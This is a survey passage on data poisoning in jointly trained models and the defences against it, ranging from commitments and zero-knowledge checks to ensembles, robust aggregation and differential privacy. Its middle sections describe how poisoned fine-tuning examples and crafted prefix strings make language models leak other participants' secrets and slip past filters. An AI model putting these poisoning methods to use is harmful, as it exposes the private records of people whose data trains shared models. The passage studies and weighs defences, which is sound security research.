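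When two hospitals train a model together, one of them supplies a large part of the data and can attack all the other's records at once. Tramèr and colleagues simulated this by having one party give all its photographs the same label. This poisoning reduced the false-positive rate at which the attacker could identify half of the other party's photographs from 24% to 3%.

False labels can also change many predictions at once. In Chaudhari and colleagues' tests, 20 owners trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and a single owner could make it misclassify 98% of 100 chosen images. This attack reduced accuracy by about ten percentage points, although they describe their attacks as invisible to ordinary accuracy tests. That description fits their backdoor better, since accuracy stayed near 99%.

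*TabPATE* (2026) found similar leaks in another kind of model, which receives its training examples along with each question. In tests on tables such as credit records, 20 mislabelled copies raised the average membership inference score from 0.73 to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Poisoned data can do harm without false labels. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added 50 examples to about 5,000 that other people had contributed for training a language model. Each poisoned example paired a request for a question on some topic, such as linear algebra, with a suitable question. This taught the model to answer such requests with questions from its training data. The share of other people's questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84%. The best filter they tested missed most of the poisoned examples.

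### Commitments to data

One remedy is to make each participant commit to its data before training starts. Many systems use Pedersen commitments, which have the form

c = m · G + o · H.

Here m is the value, o is a random number that hides it, and G and H are public elements of a mathematical group. Anyone can add commitments without opening them. For example, a commitment to 3 plus a commitment to 4 is a commitment to 7. This lets anyone check a published total against the individual commitments.

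Helen uses a different kind of commitment to stop a party from switching data during training. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), each participant publishes commitments to its update on a board from which nobody can delete anything. The participant signs the commitments together with the training round number, so nobody can reuse an old update. The central server cannot leave out or replace an update without invalidating its own proof.

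However, a hospital can commit to false records as easily as to true ones. The attacks in *Truth Serum* require the attacker to choose its data only once, before training starts, so a commitment at that point comes too late. Requiring C to commit to its records when it creates them might help, because C would not yet know which other hospitals would join or which of their patients it wanted to identify. It could still falsify records in a general way.

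### Range and norm checks

A participant can also prove in zero knowledge that its input lies within agreed limits. In federated learning, these limits usually apply to the largest number in an update and to the update's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *ByzSFL* (2025) points out that such limits are harder to enforce when encryption hides the updates, so participants have to supply proofs.

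*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a server adds up encrypted updates and drops any participant whose proof fails, so unlike SPDZ it does not have to abort. A participant took 1.1 seconds to prepare an update of about 1,000 numbers with its proofs, and 15 seconds for one of about 16,000. In simulations with 1,000 participants, a complete round took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 seconds for the closest earlier system. The privacy guarantee requires the server to follow the protocol, and the design is meant only for small models.

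*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) attaches similar proofs directly to the encrypted updates. The participants hide their updates with random masks that cancel out when the server adds the updates together. A proof that the masks cancel shows whether someone used a wrong mask, but not who, so each participant also proves that its own mask is consistent.

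These checks stop an attacker from multiplying its update a thousandfold to overwhelm the others, but they allow any false update within the limits. The tests of *Armadillo* allowed numbers up to 6 and a norm up to 512, so an attacker could submit 4 in each of 16,384 positions, which gives a norm of √16,384 × 4 = 512. Range checks on the records themselves are even weaker against false labels. "No relapse" is a valid label even when it is false, so the three records in the nearest-neighbour example would pass.

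### Proofs of local training

A hospital that trains on its own computer can falsify its update without changing any records. A zero-knowledge proof of training would prevent this, but the hospital could still commit to a false dataset and prove that it trained correctly on that data.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), by Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, suggests how much an attacker would lose if it had to train honestly. The attacker knows the format of an honest participant's records and wants a secret in them, such as a Social Security number. It trains the model to be worse at predicting similar but wrong numbers. The honest participant's training makes the true number more likely, so that number stands out, and the attacker can get it by querying the finished model. In federated learning with ten participants, one attacker obtained up to 100% of the secrets it wanted from language models.

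A proof of training would expose this, because the attacker replaces the agreed training procedure with its own. But Al Mamun and colleagues also built a version of the attack that uses only data. The attacker submits records with wrong numbers and puts a short, specially chosen string of text before each one. Ordinary training on these records has nearly the same effect as the altered procedure. With 100 such records per secret, three Llama language models gave the true number a probability above one half for at least 98 of 100 secrets, and GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, did so for 57. The paper's introduction gives a lower maximum, 86%.

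The tests of the data-only version used models trained in one place, so averaging many participants' updates might weaken the attack. The attacker also needs a model similar to the target to choose the strings. Even so, proofs of training seem likely to make this kind of attack less convenient without stopping it.

### One model per owner

In SafeNet, every owner trains a model on its own data and gives the servers shares of the model, along with some records for testing. The servers use MPC to test each model on everyone's test records and discard the models with low accuracy. To make a prediction, they run the remaining models and return the majority answer. An owner can submit any model, even one made without training, but that model has only one vote.

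The size of the majority shows how many poisoned owners a prediction can withstand. Suppose 15 of 20 models predict a relapse and 5 do not. Four owners could reduce the margin to 11 against 9 without changing the result, but a fifth could force a tie. In general, a prediction is safe against

t = ⌈(c₁ − c₂)/2⌉ − 1

poisoned owners, where c₁ and c₂ are the votes for the two most popular answers and the brackets mean rounding up.

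On the handwritten 1s and 7s, the backdoor never succeeded with up to 9 of the 20 owners poisoned, whereas one poisoned owner was enough against the single joint model. On the clothing photographs, one poisoned owner could not change any of the predictions that a model would normally make confidently, but it could change 32% of the least certain ones.

SafeNet is also much faster to train, because the slow part happens outside MPC. With the malicious-secure four-server protocol, the servers needed about 6 minutes, compared with almost 4 hours for ten passes of ordinary MPC training. Each prediction takes 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because the servers have to run every model.

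The difficulty is that every owner must be able to train a reasonably good model alone, and many organisations train together precisely because they cannot. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that the ensemble is likely to predict correctly if the number of poisoned owners is at most

m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)),

where p is now the highest error rate of an honest owner's model. Ten owners with 20% error rates can tolerate three poisoned ones, but at 40% they can tolerate only one. Two owners cannot tolerate any, however good their models are, unless the models never make mistakes. The proof also assumes that the models make their mistakes independently, which seems optimistic for hospitals, because the same difficult cases are likely to mislead several of them.

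On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the combined models of ten owners were right 62.8% of the time, close to the 65% that a model trained on all the data achieved. But the answer was both correct and safe against poisoned data from any two owners for only 39.8% of the photographs.

### Discarding unusual updates

Robust aggregation keeps a single joint model but limits the influence of outliers. Suppose five hospitals propose to change a weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50. The average is 10.84, but the median is 1.1, so using the median gives the fifth hospital very little influence. Other rules discard the most extreme values before averaging, or exclude whole updates that differ too much from the rest.

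Lesaignoux and colleagues use the last approach because medians require sorting, which is slow to prove in zero knowledge. Their server computes the cosine similarity between each update and the average, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. It excludes updates below a threshold, averages the rest, and publishes a proof that it did both correctly. Across three datasets and six attacks, the average accuracy loss was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the median and 1.8 for an earlier method of theirs that is impractical to prove. The proofs take up hundreds of megabytes and took minutes to create and check at the scale tested. The results measure overall accuracy, so they would not reveal a backdoor.

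The main objection to robust aggregation is that honest data can be unusual too. If nine general hospitals and a children's hospital train together, the children's hospital may well send the most unusual update. Excluding that update would leave out the records the other hospitals most lack, and the model might fail on children while its average accuracy looked fine. SafeNet's accuracy filter carries the same risk.

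A threshold set at the average similarity makes this worse, because some updates always fall below it. If four honest hospitals have similarities of 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, the server excludes the two below the average of 0.95. Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that their method could needlessly exclude up to half of the honest participants. They propose an additional test of whether there is any reason to split the group, but did not use it in the accuracy experiments.

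They also keep the exclusions secret, even from the participants concerned, so that attackers can't learn to stay just above the threshold. The children's hospital would not find out that its data had been left out of the model. The server's operator would know, because in this design the server receives every update unencrypted. A consortium that chose MPC for privacy may not accept that access.

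Robust aggregation and SafeNet both need most participants to be honest. SPDZ can guarantee a correct computation even if nine of ten hospitals collude, but if those nine also poison their data, the tenth hospital's true records are the outlier.

### Tracing a bad prediction

An audit could look for the source of a bad prediction. The simplest method is to retrain the model without one owner's data and see whether the prediction changes. In the nearest-neighbour example, removing C's records would restore the correct answer. Testing ten hospitals this way would take ten more training runs. If C and another hospital had both submitted the false copies, removing only one hospital's data would not change the prediction, and testing every pair would take 45 runs. In SafeNet, the owners could instead agree to reveal the votes on a disputed prediction, which would require no retraining but would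 disclose something about each owner's model.

Finding the responsible records doesn't prove bad intent, since honest hospitals mislabel records too. An auditor would have to compare the records with the original scans or laboratory reports. Commitments stop a hospital from replacing its records before the auditor arrives. A hospital that expected such an audit would have something to lose by submitting false data, so audits could provide some of the deterrence that the cryptographic definitions cannot.

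Membership inference is not a reliable way for auditors to establish whose data a model was trained on. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how poisoning can make these tests wrongly identify a record as part of the training data or as absent from it. It also proves that the better a test works on clean data, the more vulnerable it is to this attack. Secretly excluding updates, as Lesaignoux and colleagues do, would also make tracing harder, because only the server would know whose updates went into the model.

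### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds enough noise that including or removing a record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most eᵇ. Here b is the privacy budget, which is usually written ε but is unrelated to the deterrence factor. The factor eᵇ is about 1.1 when b = 0.1, so an observer learns very little, but it is about 22,000 when b = 10. The guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one, so Tramèr and colleagues expect it to prevent their attack.

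Al Mamun and colleagues say they can get around it. Their attacker ranks candidates for the secret number by how well the poisoned model predicts each one compared with slightly altered versions of it. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with a single secret.

| Privacy budget | Model's error (lower is better) | Rank of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | Top 100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | Top 100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | Top 50 |
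| Infinite, with some noise | 3.20 | Top 5 |
| Infinite, with less noise | 1.90 | First |
| Infinite, with almost no noise | 0.71 | First |

The attack ranked the true number first only when the privacy budget was infinite, and an infinite budget guarantees no privacy. With budgets of 10 and 100, the true number scored below the average wrong number, so its place in the top 100 means little. The experiment is better evidence that differential privacy reduces accuracy, because every model with a finite budget had more than five times the error of the model with an infinite budget.

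SafeNet can add noise to the vote counts instead of to the training, which protects an owner's whole dataset rather than one record. Replacing one owner's model moves at most one vote from one answer to another, so noise of scale 2/b is enough for a privacy budget of b per query. With b = 1, the noise would reverse a result of 15 votes to 5 about 1% of the time, but it would reverse a 2 to 1 result among three hospitals 38% of the time. The budget adds up across queries, so a hundred queries at b = 0.1 use a total of 10.

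The table shows what each remedy covers when it works as intended.

| Remedy | Corrupted data | Local training | Joint computation | Output leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert or malicious-secure protocol | No | No | Yes; a covert protocol only with probability ε | No |
| Commitments | Only changes made after the commitment | No | Only switched or omitted inputs | No |
| Range and norm checks | Only values outside the limits | Only updates outside the limits | No | No |
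| Proofs of local training | No | Yes | No | No |
| One model per owner (SafeNet) | Yes, if few enough owners are poisoned | Yes, under the same condition | Only with a malicious-secure protocol | Only with noisy votes |
| Robust aggregation | Partly, if most participants are honest | Partly, under the same condition | Only with proofs by the server | No |
| Audits | After the fact | Only if the auditor repeats the training | Only if the auditor replays the run | No |
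| Differential privacy | Limits the effect of a few records | No | No | Yes, within the privacy budget |
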